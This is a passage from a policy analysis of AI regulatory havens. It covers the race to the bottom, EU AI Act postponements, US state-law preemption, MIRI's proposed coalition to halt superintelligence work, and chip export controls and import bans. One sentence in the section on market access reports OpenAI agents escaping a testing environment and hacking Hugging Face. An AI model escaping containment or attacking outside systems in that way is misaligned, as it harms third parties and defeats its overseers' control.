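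The minimum tax also depends on another state being able to collect the tax that a haven doesn't. A state can't go back and carry out a safety test that a haven didn't require, but it could still remove the reward for leaving by charging the developer whatever the developer had saved by leaving. In the earlier worked example, a developer escaping a reporting duty would be charged up to $300 million a year, which is plausible. For a developer escaping a ban, the charge would have to take nearly all of a $20 billion project, and the dangerous work would already have happened.

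Rich countries could use market access to impose some of the constraints on AI developers that ports impose on ships. Most developers need customers in those countries, which could insist on testing a model before it goes on sale. However, a ship inspector can see a rusty hull or a missing lifeboat, while a test of a finished model shows much less about how the developer trained it or what happened during development. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in 2026 escaped from a testing environment, and a check at the point of sale would not have stopped them. A developer could also keep its best model for its own research or for trading on financial markets, so the model would never reach an inspector. Inspectors would have to enter the data centre to examine it, and in a haven they would have to ask the government that invited the developer for access.

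Tolerance for failure may be the largest difference. If the minimum tax stops 40% of profit shifting, governments get 40% of the benefit and can work on the rest later. Panama is on the White List even though inspectors detained its ships in about one inspection in 17. Partial success would also be well worth having against AI-written fraud or propaganda, because each case prevented helps someone.

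Partial coverage protects less against a danger that could harm everyone at once. Suppose an agreement covers every developer except one, and that one has a 2% chance of causing a worldwide catastrophe each year. Over 20 years, the chance is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. Gaps in coverage can last longer than that. The Paris MoU on ship inspections dates from 1982, and more than four decades later some of the ships its members would most like to inspect still stay out of their ports.

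## How a haven puts pressure on rules elsewhere

A haven can affect another state's rules before it takes any business from that state. Legislators may weaken or postpone a rule because they expect firms to leave, or expect foreign rivals to undercut the firms that stay. If other states respond by loosening their own rules, this becomes a race to the bottom.

The argument is older than AI. In 1933 Louis Brandeis, a justice of the US Supreme Court, described how American states had attracted company registrations by dropping their limits on corporations, in a race "not of diligence but of laxity". William Cary, a former head of the federal securities regulator, made a similar complaint about Delaware in 1974. The law professor Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that investors would pay less for shares in a company if its state let managers cheat them, so managers who needed capital would choose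 a state with good law, and competition would improve the rules.

Winter's reply works if the people at risk can refuse the deal or demand a better price, as shareholders can. Someone whose savings an AI agent steals has probably never dealt with its developer, so the developer doesn't lose that person's business or have to offer them better terms when it chooses a state with weak safety rules. Competition might well improve the AI rules that protect investors and customers while weakening those that protect everyone else.

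### How fear of a haven weakens rules

Companies often mention other countries when they lobby, and Abiri gives several examples. OpenAI told the British government in 2025 that investment and talent would flow to places whose rules encourage AI development. Tech Nation, a British industry group, told a parliamentary committee that 43% of the founders it surveyed were considering moving their headquarters abroad. Anthropic warned the US government that developers might have to move overseas, but the reason it gave was an energy shortage.

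Developers have rarely carried out a threat to leave. Such threats can still work, because legislators can't easily check a firm's costs. Giving in to a bluff can also be politically safer than ignoring a real threat, because voters will notice lost jobs, while the harm from a weaker rule may not appear for years and voters may never connect it with the decision.

Firms that stay also worry about cheaper rivals. In the earlier worked example, complying with a reporting duty cost a developer $300 million a year, or 3% of its $10 billion of home revenue. A rival that avoided the duty could charge about 3% less, though no rival could avoid a duty that applied to everyone selling in the home state. But 3% is a small advantage in this industry. Abiri cites a 280-fold fall in the cost of running models between November 2022 and October 2024, which averages out to a fall of 3% about every four days,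 or half about every three months. A rule that delayed a product by three months would therefore put a firm at a much bigger disadvantage than the reporting duty would.

Governments can also fear falling behind another country even if no firm moves. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". China's government seems to have made a similar calculation. The final version of its 2023 rules on generative AI dropped the draft's general licensing requirement but kept security assessments and strict controls on content. Abiri calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which a state gives up safety oversight now, hoping to gain a lead that will let it set the rules later.

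### How strict rules spread

Strict rules can also spread from one state to others. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect in *Trading Up* (1995). California has long set stricter limits on vehicle emissions than the federal government, and other states can adopt them. Carmakers built cleaner cars to keep selling in California, and national standards later moved towards California's. Firms that already meet a strict rule may lobby for it elsewhere so that their competitors bear the same cost.

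The legal scholar Anu Bradford extended the idea to the EU in a 2012 article and then in *The Brussels Effect* (2020). She argues that a jurisdiction can set standards for the whole world if it has a large market, strict rules and the ability to enforce them. The rules must also apply to something that can't easily leave, such as consumers, and firms must find it impractical or too expensive to make a separate version for other markets.

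The cost of a separate version matters a great deal in AI. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion training a model and earns $500 million of profit in a strict market that requires $100 million of safety work during training. Leaving that market would lose the developer $500 million, and training a second model for everyone else would cost another $1 billion, so it does the safety work once and sells the same model everywhere.

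Now suppose the strict market requires labels on AI-generated images. Labelling them worldwide would cost the developer $100 million in lost sales, but labelling them only in that market would cost $20 million. A setting that shows labels only to users there costs $5 million, so the developer pays $25 million and leaves images elsewhere unlabelled. If the safety work in the first case cost $600 million, the developer would abandon the strict market. Strict rules therefore spread best when they apply to the model itself and cost less than the market is worth.

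The EU's duties to test frontier models and protect them from theft fit this description. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025, although Meta refused. Their tests and security measures therefore cover models they also sell outside the EU. The evidence that companies apply the EU's rules on uses of AI elsewhere is weaker. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* predicted in 2022 that large American companies were especially likely to apply the rules for "high-risk" systems outside Europe, but the EU has since postponed those rules.

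The California effect has worked quickly among American states. New York and Illinois followed the core of California's frontier AI law, and Illinois then added an audit requirement. A developer that complied with one state's law could reuse most of its work for the others. But this effect depends on the federal government's permission. In June 2025 President Trump signed resolutions cancelling federal approval for three of California's newer vehicle rules, and California sued to restore them.

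### What the EU postponed

In July 2025 executives of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked the EU to pause the AI Act's main duties for two years. The European Commission initially refused, and the Act's duties for general-purpose models began on schedule that August. In November the Commission proposed amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, that would delay the rules for high-risk systems, which include those that screen job applicants and those built into medical devices.

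Parliament gave final approval in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The member states' governments gave theirs later that month, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

| Rule | Original date | Date after the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
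| Fines for providers of those models | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | August 2026 | December 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |

One official reason was that the technical standards were late. A company that follows an approved standard can presume that it complies with the matching part of the Act. The European standards bodies missed deadlines for the high-risk standards in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date. Without the others, companies would have had to work out for themselves what many of the duties required.

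Politicians also talked about competitiveness. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, links this language to Mario Draghi's 2024 report on Europe's weak economic performance. She thinks the Act overregulates and calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real", because they mostly buy time. The amendments did make some lasting changes, such as removing overlapping rules for machinery and simplifying duties for smaller organisations.

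The amendments also made the Act stricter in places. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, an article from a European research project, notes new restrictions on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and on intimate deepfakes made without the subject's consent. A government that wanted only to undercut other states would have had little reason to add these.

A decision outside the Act may have weakened protection more permanently. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw a proposed directive that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to win compensation, saying it saw no prospect of agreement. The same week, the American vice president, JD Vance, warned European leaders in Paris against excessive AI regulation, but the directive had already been stuck for years.

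### The American fight over state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Republicans revived the idea in November, as Quinlan reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). That month Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard", according to Jung's *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026).

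In December Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws were "onerous". An executive order can direct federal agencies but can't repeal a state law. According to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead* (2026), Trump argued that letting states clutter the field with rules was too risky in the race with China. The order also told the Commerce Department to list onerous laws by 11 March 2026. After that deadline, law firm Jenner & Block's briefing *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* noted that the department had not released a list.

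Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) pointed out that the order named only one state law, Colorado's. That 2024 law was meant to prevent AI systems from discriminating in decisions about matters such as jobs and loans. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop it, and the Justice Department moved to join the case in April. The government argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, partly because it required companies to prevent unintended differences in outcomes by race and sex. The government's argument did not cite the threat of companies leaving.

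Colorado replaced the law in May, before any court had ruled. The new version relies mainly on notices to the people affected. EPIC, a privacy group, said the rewrite removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Governor Jared Polis had worried about the effect on Colorado's technology industry when he signed the original law, so the lawsuits were probably not the only reason for the change.

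Other states continued to legislate. State legislators, including some Republicans, introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and Illinois passed its frontier law almost unanimously. But legislators had narrowed their aims after governors rejected broader bills as too burdensome for the industry. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter frontier bill in 2024 and signed the milder SB 53 a year later. Concern for a local industry can therefore weaken a rule before it becomes law, and counting only repeals misses this effect.

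Congress has moved from blocking state rules towards replacing them. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the draft Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would override state laws for three years. In return, it would create federal rules on transparency, incident reporting, whistleblowers and independent verification, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

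Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers covering risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would also let the federal government restrict a frontier model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day, compared with New York's maximum of $3 million for a repeated violation. In September, Senate negotiators were also considering letting the federal government block unsafe models, imposing a duty of care and overriding state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

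None of these proposals became law before the November elections. In late September, News From The States judged in *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) that Congress might plausibly pass, at most, a weak measure on electricity costs before the elections. Democrats will control both chambers from January, according to Smith's *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026). Trahan now wants the FRONTIER Act to set a floor, so states could keep stricter rules but not weaker ones.

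A federal floor, which sets minimum rules that states can exceed, would limit the race to the bottom among American states while preserving the California effect. A ceiling, which stops states from going further than federal law, would end both. The 2025 moratorium would have blocked state rules without replacing them with a federal safety law, so it was the proposal most likely to turn the United States into a haven.

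### The United States as a haven

The earlier tax analysis suggested that small states have the most to gain from undercutting others. The United States is an exception because it already has the industry. A European laboratory would need much less persuading to move there than to Patagonia, because it would find investors, chips and experienced staff. Abiri puts private AI investment in 2024 at $109 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China.

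Other governments would also find it harder to resist a large haven. Europe could ban models from a small host state without much harm to its own businesses, but many of those businesses rely on American models. The United States can also retaliate, as it threatened to do over the global minimum tax. Abiri describes the Trump administration pressing its allies to deregulate, which a small haven could not do.

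The same advantages give the United States less need to loosen its rules, as Baldwin and Krugman's work on agglomeration suggests. American legislators who fear losing AI companies to Singapore or the Gulf are probably underestimating what those companies would give up by moving.

At present the United States is only partly a haven. It has no federal licensing system for frontier models, but the state laws apply, and a European company that moved there would still have European duties as long as it kept its European customers.

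### Whether weaker rules buy a lead

Abiri argues that loosening rules to get ahead makes sense only if three assumptions hold, and he rejects all three. The assumptions are that the extra speed produces a lasting lead, that safety rules slow developers substantially, and that the lead improves security by more than the missing safeguards reduce it.

An example with invented numbers shows why the lead matters. Two states each choose strict or loose rules. If only one loosens its rules, it gains a lead worth some number of points, and the other loses the same number. If both loosen, neither gets a lead. Each state that loosens also creates risks that lower each state's score by 2 points. The table shows the result for one of the states.

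| Value of the lead | This state's choice | If the other is strict | If the other is loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | Strict | 0 | −5 |
| 3 points | Loose | 1 | −4 |
| 1 point | Strict | 0 | −3 |
| 1 point | Loose | −1 | −4 |

If the lead is worth 3 points, each state does better by loosening its rules whatever the other does, but when both loosen, each ends up at −4 instead of the 0 it would get if both stayed strict. They need an agreement to avoid this. If the lead is worth only 1 point, each state does better by staying strict, even if the other loosens. Abiri's title, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, suggests the first situation, but his evidence that leads don't last points to the second. If he is right about that, governments that loosen their rules are making a mistake they could correct on their own.

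He cites test scores to support his view that leads are short. During 2024 the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 17.5 to 0.3 percentage points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 24.3 to 1.6 points on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. The gaps narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity. Researchers change jobs, companies publish models, and later developers can often match a result much more cheaply. But gaps also shrink when the leading models approach a perfect score, so a small gap can make rivals look closer than they are.

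A lead of a few months could be more valuable if AI speeds up AI research. Abiri attributes this argument to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and answers that early regulation of nuclear, chemical and biological technology gave compliant countries lasting advantages. That answer is weak, because none of those technologies could help invent its own successor. He is more convincing when he argues that a state racing without safeguards might lose control of its model or let someone steal it.

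The rapid spread of AI also limits what strict rules can do. If rivals can copy a dangerous ability within months, a state that forbids it will soon face it from abroad. Its rules would still reduce accidents in its own laboratories and make theft harder, and the delay could give it time to prepare defences.

Abiri's evidence on whether rules slow developers is mixed. After a 1992 law charged drug companies fees to pay for faster reviews, the median American review time for new drugs eventually fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9. This shows that a well-funded regulator can work faster, but 9.9 months would be a long wait for a new AI model. To show that China regulates too, he notes that a security assessment delayed Baidu's ERNIE Bot by about six months, which is also evidence that safety rules can cause serious delays.

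### The case for competition between rule-makers

*Will the US Be a Safe Harbor for AI*, a 2025 opinion piece from Human Progress, supports havens. It argues that governments should compete for AI companies as restaurants compete for customers, and that licensing would protect established developers such as OpenAI from newcomers. As a warning, it cites the American merchant fleet, whose share of world capacity fell from 50% in the 1950s to 0.57% as shipowners registered their ships elsewhere.

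The piece recommends Singapore, Estonia, the United Arab Emirates and El Salvador, largely for their low taxes. Estonia is in the EU, so a company there has the same duties under the AI Act as one in Paris. The shipping comparison leaves out port inspections, which pushed the large open registries to raise their safety standards. Restaurants are also a poor comparison, because a bad meal mostly harms the person who chose the restaurant.

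Still, Abiri accepts that heavy rules have costs. He cites estimates that the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking reform of 2010, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year. In one survey, 90% of small banks reported higher compliance costs, and many stopped offering some mortgages and credit lines. A rule with a large fixed cost favours companies big enough to absorb it. American state laws reduce this problem by exempting smaller developers from the heaviest duties.

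Competition can also spread better rules. Britain's financial regulator pioneered the regulatory sandbox in 2015, and more than 50 countries have since copied the idea. The sandbox reportedly cut the time companies needed to get authorisation by 40%. An AI regulator that could test models quickly and predictably might attract developers in the same way.

States barred from competing through weaker safety rules would probably compete in other ways. The legal scholar Richard Revesz argued in 1992 that if federal law stopped American states from attracting industry with weaker pollution rules, they would offer lower taxes or weaker worker protection instead. An international minimum standard for AI could similarly lead host states to offer more tax breaks and cheaper power. These concessions would be costly, but mainly to the host's own residents.

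### How much loosening comes from fear of relocation

Officials rarely say that they weakened a rule to keep a company from leaving, and "competitiveness" can mean that or several other things. Asking whether a company could have escaped the rule by moving helps identify their reason.

Missing standards and complaints from European companies about costs explain the EU's delay of its high-risk AI rules better than pressure from havens does. The rules cover systems that companies sell in the EU, wherever they develop them, so moving development to a haven would not exempt them. If the EU had mainly feared losing frontier laboratories, it would probably have delayed the duties for general-purpose models first, but it left those on schedule.

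Colorado's law similarly covered out-of-state developers doing business there. The federal campaign against state laws was driven less by fear that developers would relocate than by the race with China, dislike of anti-discrimination rules and companies' wish for a single standard. Britain is a better example of that fear. Abiri reports that the British government delayed a comprehensive AI bill partly because policymakers worried that prescriptive rules might scare off investment.

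Fear of relocation therefore seems to have caused only a small part of the loosening since 2025. Fear of falling behind other countries and ordinary complaints about costs probably mattered much more. These causes can't be separated exactly, because a company that complains about costs is often hinting that it might invest elsewhere.

Evidence of danger can also push governments toward stricter rules. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift afterwards among Trump administration officials, who had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI. Washington became more willing to regulate developers, even though they had as many places to relocate to as before. Bullock considered the Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed,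 but thought its override of state laws would make it harmful overall.

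## Whether a ban would create havens and how they could be closed

Opponents of a pause on frontier AI argue that havens would defeat it, while supporters have worked out in some detail how to stop havens from forming.

### The objection to a partial pause

The AI researcher Nora Belrose set out the objection in 2023, when campaigners wanted developers to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then the leading model. Belrose argued that campaigners wanted a pause that every relevant government would join, but would probably get a narrower one, perhaps covering the United States and some of its allies. Any government could gain a great deal by staying out, or by signing and carrying on in secret. The ban on chemical weapons did not reassure Belrose, because advanced AI would be much more useful.

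Belrose expected governments outside a partial pause to court AI investment and try to get ahead. The researchers who worried least about safety would join laboratories there, and some could work remotely. Frontier work would then be done by less careful people than before. As the outsiders caught up, political pressure to lift the pause would grow, so their progress would in effect determine how long it lasted.

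Ending the pause abruptly would also be dangerous. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power a dollar could buy doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate, a dollar would buy 16 times as much after a ten-year pause. Developers could use the whole improvement at once, and would have little time to study one generation of models before building the next.

Evidence from other industries supports only part of this. Bitcoin miners left China within months of its ban, but American stem-cell scientists mostly looked for other money or foreign partners, and no single haven emerged. Nobody seems to have tested whether the least careful people leave first, though it is plausible, since a researcher who thinks the work is dangerous has less reason to go abroad to do it. The deadline is more worrying because it doesn't depend on anyone moving, since a rival that already has good laboratories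 can keep working.

Belrose also argued that a pause would hold back safety research by limiting it to weak models, but this argument has become less convincing. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, agrees in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that slowing down made little sense in 2023. But he thinks today's models give researchers so much to study that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

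### MIRI's proposed coalition

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. Its Technical Governance Team wants a halt but accepts that it would fail if developers outside it could carry on. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China stopped too but neither country did anything about developers elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

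They therefore propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would stop the work at home and suppress it elsewhere. Members would ban any training run of more than 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The limit for the ban is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk and a hundredth of the New York and Illinois threshold. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, would have exceeded it by a factor of four. People could keep using existing models.

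Nobody in a member state could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would spare hobbyists and most small firms but cover many universities.

In a separate essay, MIRI proposes denying advanced chips to states that stay outside the coalition, forbidding members' citizens and companies to help them, and banning their AI services from members' markets. States that joined would get supervised access to the coalition's computers, and poorer ones would also get technical help and funding for part of their costs. If a government kept trying to build superintelligence, the coalition would impose sanctions, then disrupt the project with cyber operations, and as a last resort seize or destroy the hardware.

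MIRI offers North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world can treat a state that pursues a forbidden technology. North Korea is an awkward example because it left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, tested a bomb in 2006 and has kept its weapons despite some of the heaviest sanctions ever imposed. The world has survived that failure, but in MIRI's view it could not survive a similar one with superintelligence. Iran is closer to what the plan would need, because other states repeatedly sabotaged its nuclear programme.

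### Chip export licences

Export controls suit AI chips because so few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the smallest circuits. Three companies, two Korean and one American, dominate the market for the fast memory the chips need. If these companies' governments agreed to stop exports to a country with no chip industry, that country could not replace the chips it lost.

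The United States claims authority to control many advanced chips that foreign factories make with American technology. Its policy on using that authority has changed repeatedly.

In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have put chip exports worldwide under a tiered licensing system. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, and in January 2026 it also relaxed its policy towards China. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials review applications to sell certain chips there case by case instead of presuming they will refuse them. The conditions in the Federal Register limit shipments of each product to China and Macau to half the amount shipped to American customers. Since July, the government of the United Arab Emirates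 and approved companies have been able to get advanced chips without a licence, according to another notice in the Federal Register (2026).

Other changes made the controls stricter. Guidance from June confirmed that companies with headquarters or a parent in China need a licence wherever in the world they take delivery, as the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) explained. A new rule that took effect on 19 November extended the controls to rented computing. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre providing significant computing to companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million points on an official measure of processing performance, equal to roughly 760 H100s at about 15,800 points each. Data centres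 that already serve such companies above this level have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

The same rule requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials fear that buyers there will pass them on. Companies with an American parent are exempt, although exporters must report the sales. An American laboratory escaping a ban at home could therefore take its chips to Johor, in Malaysia, without a licence. The controls are meant to keep computing power away from Chinese companies and do not depend on whether a developer's work is safe.

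The United States could change that fairly easily by adding a condition on the size of a data centre's training runs, since the November rule already makes a licence depend on whom the data centre serves. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule applies however little American content a product contains, and that it still applies if a data centre changes its use after delivery. Both features would help against a developer that switched an ordinary data centre to forbidden training.

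The coalition would have to persuade the governments of chip-exporting countries to give up sales for many years. The record since January 2025 suggests that a haven's investors could reasonably expect the policy to change before their chips wore out.

Export controls also do nothing about chips a haven already has. MIRI expects those chips to lose their importance as they break down and become outdated, but better algorithms let the remaining chips do more. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. Suppose a haven is cut off from new chips and loses a fifth of its remaining ones each year. After four years it has 41% of its chips left, but its algorithms are 81 times as efficient, so it can do the equivalent of about 33 times as much training as at the start.

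To make such a haven weaker each year, the coalition would have to hold algorithmic improvement below a factor of 1.25 a year. The historical factor of three came from an industry with thousands of researchers and enormous computers for experiments, and an isolated haven would surely progress more slowly. MIRI thinks that a rogue state with little computing would need many years of research to cancel out the coalition's advantage. Still, the need to slow algorithmic progress is why MIRI's plan restricts research as well as chips, and the research restrictions are the part most likely to alarm scientists.

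### Duties that follow people abroad

MIRI's agreement would make it illegal for members' citizens and companies to fund, host, supervise, teach, publish or equip banned research anywhere in the world. Researchers who moved to a haven would risk arrest if they came home or visited another member state. The coalition would also pay former AI developers to do safer research, partly so that a haven would have to offer more to hire them. Whistleblowers who exposed banned projects would get protection and asylum.

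Such duties already exist in other fields. The US Atomic Energy Act forbids Americans to help produce nuclear material abroad without permission, and since October 2022 American citizens have needed a licence to support the production of advanced chips at certain Chinese factories. States sometimes enforce these duties. Virgil Griffith, an American programmer living in Singapore, spoke about cryptocurrency at a conference in North Korea in 2019. Agents arrested him in Los Angeles later that year, and in 2022 a court sentenced him to more than five years in prison for conspiring to help North Korea evade sanctions.

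The small number of people involved would make havens easier to close. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands have the skills to contribute to frontier research. Their governments could interview them, as they do with some nuclear and intelligence staff. But each departure would also do more damage, and MIRI concedes that even a few emigrants could give an outsider disproportionate capability.

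Enforcing the duty depends mainly on the researcher's own government, since a haven would be unlikely to extradite someone it had invited. The duty can't bind people from countries outside the coalition. China reportedly barred two Manus executives from leaving while it reviewed the company's sale to Meta, but a democracy would find it hard to stop researchers from travelling merely because they might do forbidden work. A ban on publishing could also conflict with free-speech law, especially in the United States.

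A duty on investors would probably work better than one on researchers. A frontier project needs billions of dollars, and most people who could provide that much have property in countries where a court could seize it. The Gulf states' sovereign wealth funds are the obvious exception.

Restrictions on human researchers would matter less if AI did more of the research. Amodei wrote in September that progress had been much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to build its successors. A developer can copy such a model to another country, where it could do some of the work of researchers who didn't move. Scher and colleagues designed their agreement to stop development before a model can substantially automate AI development. They accept that after that point governments would have to control how people use the model as well as how they train it, which would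 require more invasive measures.

### Refusing what a haven sells

An import ban reduces the reward for moving to a haven. It works without the host state's help because it acts on customers. Other states need only pass laws against buying AI services from the haven and enforce them against their own companies.

The effect of an import ban depends heavily on the size of the coalition's market. In the earlier worked example, a developer escaped a ban by moving a project worth $20 billion at a cost of $1 billion. Suppose the project's value is spread evenly over its potential customers. If the coalition has 80% of them, its import ban destroys $16 billion of the value, and the developer still comes out $3 billion ahead. The move stops paying only when the coalition has 95% of the customers. Import bans and chip controls are much more effective together. If chip controls raised the cost of moving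 to $8 billion, the coalition would need only 60% of the customers.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes organising import bans through a new International AI Organization. The organisation would set minimum safety standards and certify states rather than individual firms or projects. Each state's regulator would apply the standards to developers, and the organisation would check that the regulator did so. States with leading laboratories might accept this more readily than international inspection of those laboratories, because foreign inspectors could learn their secrets.

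Members would refuse goods from any country if the supply chain included AI from an uncertified state. If a Brazilian company designed a drug with a haven's model, for example, a certified state could refuse the drug. A haven would therefore risk losing customers both for its models and for products developed with them. Members could also withhold specialised chips from the uncertified state.

Members would need pressure to enforce these bans, since each would prefer to leave the cost of a trade dispute to the others. Trager and colleagues suggest requiring a state to write the bans into its own law before it can be certified. A member that stopped enforcing them could then lose its certificate and face the same bans. Enforcement usually requires states to coordinate, but under this scheme it would continue unless they coordinated to stop it. The idea resembles the Financial Action Task Force's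 blacklists, but it would restrict trade rather than banking.

Tracing AI through a supply chain would be much harder than inspecting a ship in port. A car contains code from many suppliers, and a line written by a forbidden model looks much like any other. Customs officers could require importers to prove where their AI came from. An American law of 2021 works this way for goods from Xinjiang, which officials presume to involve forced labour unless the importer shows otherwise. Such proof may be practical for drugs or aircraft, which already come with extensive paperwork. For ordinary software, requiring it would mostly burden companies that had done nothing wrong, and the burden would be heavy.

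World trade rules are another obstacle, because they generally forbid states to treat similar products differently based on their origin, though they allow exceptions for health and national security. A haven would probably challenge the bans, and might win if the certified states had no agreed evidence that its models were dangerous.

The proposal also leaves out military AI and other systems that a state builds under its direct authority for sensitive purposes. Trager and colleagues started with civilian AI because private firms do most frontier development and military agreements would take longer. A government that wanted to continue development could therefore put its leading project under military control, where certification and the loss of foreign customers would matter little.

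### China's draft export controls

A home state can also try to keep its technology from reaching a haven. On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some of which involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse.

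Under these controls, a Chinese developer would need permission to move a restricted model to servers in a haven. The draft would let Chinese regulators decide before the technology left, whereas in the Manus case they acted months after the company had closed its Chinese offices. The final list is pending, but exporters of the listed technologies must already register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

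The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. This leaves a large gap for anyone worried about havens, because the best openly available models are Chinese. A laboratory in a haven could start from one of them and would need only the computing power to improve it. China may well accept this risk because open models spread its technology and influence.

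American controls on models are less settled. The November chip rule removed the AI Diffusion Rule's classification for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Yet earlier in 2026 Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, as Fortune (2026) reported. The United States has concentrated on controlling chips, and China increasingly on controlling models and know-how. Neither government designed its controls to support a ban on dangerous development, but a coalition that included both would have a good deal to build on.

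### Small havens and great powers

The tools work very differently against a small host state than against a great power that declines to join.

| | Small haven | Great power outside the coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Imports them all | Makes some, or controls part of the supply |
| Researchers and money | Mostly foreign, so other states' laws can reach them | Mostly domestic |
| Customers | Mostly abroad | A large home market |
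| Ability to retaliate | Slight | Tariffs, export bans, military threats |
| Use of force against it | Possible, though legally doubtful | Could start a major war |

Argentina could not build a frontier data centre if the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands refused to supply it. Abu Dhabi has more money and more influence in Washington, as its licence-free access to chips shows, but the United States could withdraw that access. A coalition that included these four supplier countries could probably close a small haven, or at least keep it well behind the frontier for some years. A smaller penalty would be enough if the coalition acted early, because a haven below the tipping point shrinks under a penalty that an established one would survive.

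This depends on China as well as the United States. China is trying to reproduce every stage of the chip supply chain, although MIRI considers its progress slow. If China stayed outside the coalition, it could sell its own chips to small havens or rent them computing power. The havens would have to accept inferior chips but would no longer depend on the coalition. A small haven with a great power's protection is therefore closer to the right-hand column than its size suggests.

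Chip controls can slow China, though not stop it. Tarun Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, called access to chips and chip-making tools the most significant controllable factor in whether China catches up. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in the controls. Yet in its analysis of the rivalry up to 2028, Anthropic describes a substantial lead for the democracies in computing power, while treating Chinese laboratories as closer rivals in model capability. If those laboratories are only about six months behind, as Scher and colleagues suggest, an American pause that relied on chip controls alone would have to be short.

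The United States would be even harder to pressure if it stayed outside a ban. It has about half of the world's computing capacity and designs most of the chips. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could in theory refuse to supply machines, manufacturing and memory, but Taiwan and South Korea rely on American military support. A coalition is unlikely to try to close an American haven through trade restrictions. Belrose's objection is therefore much stronger when a great power stays out of the ban than when only small states do.

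### The cost and power of enforcement

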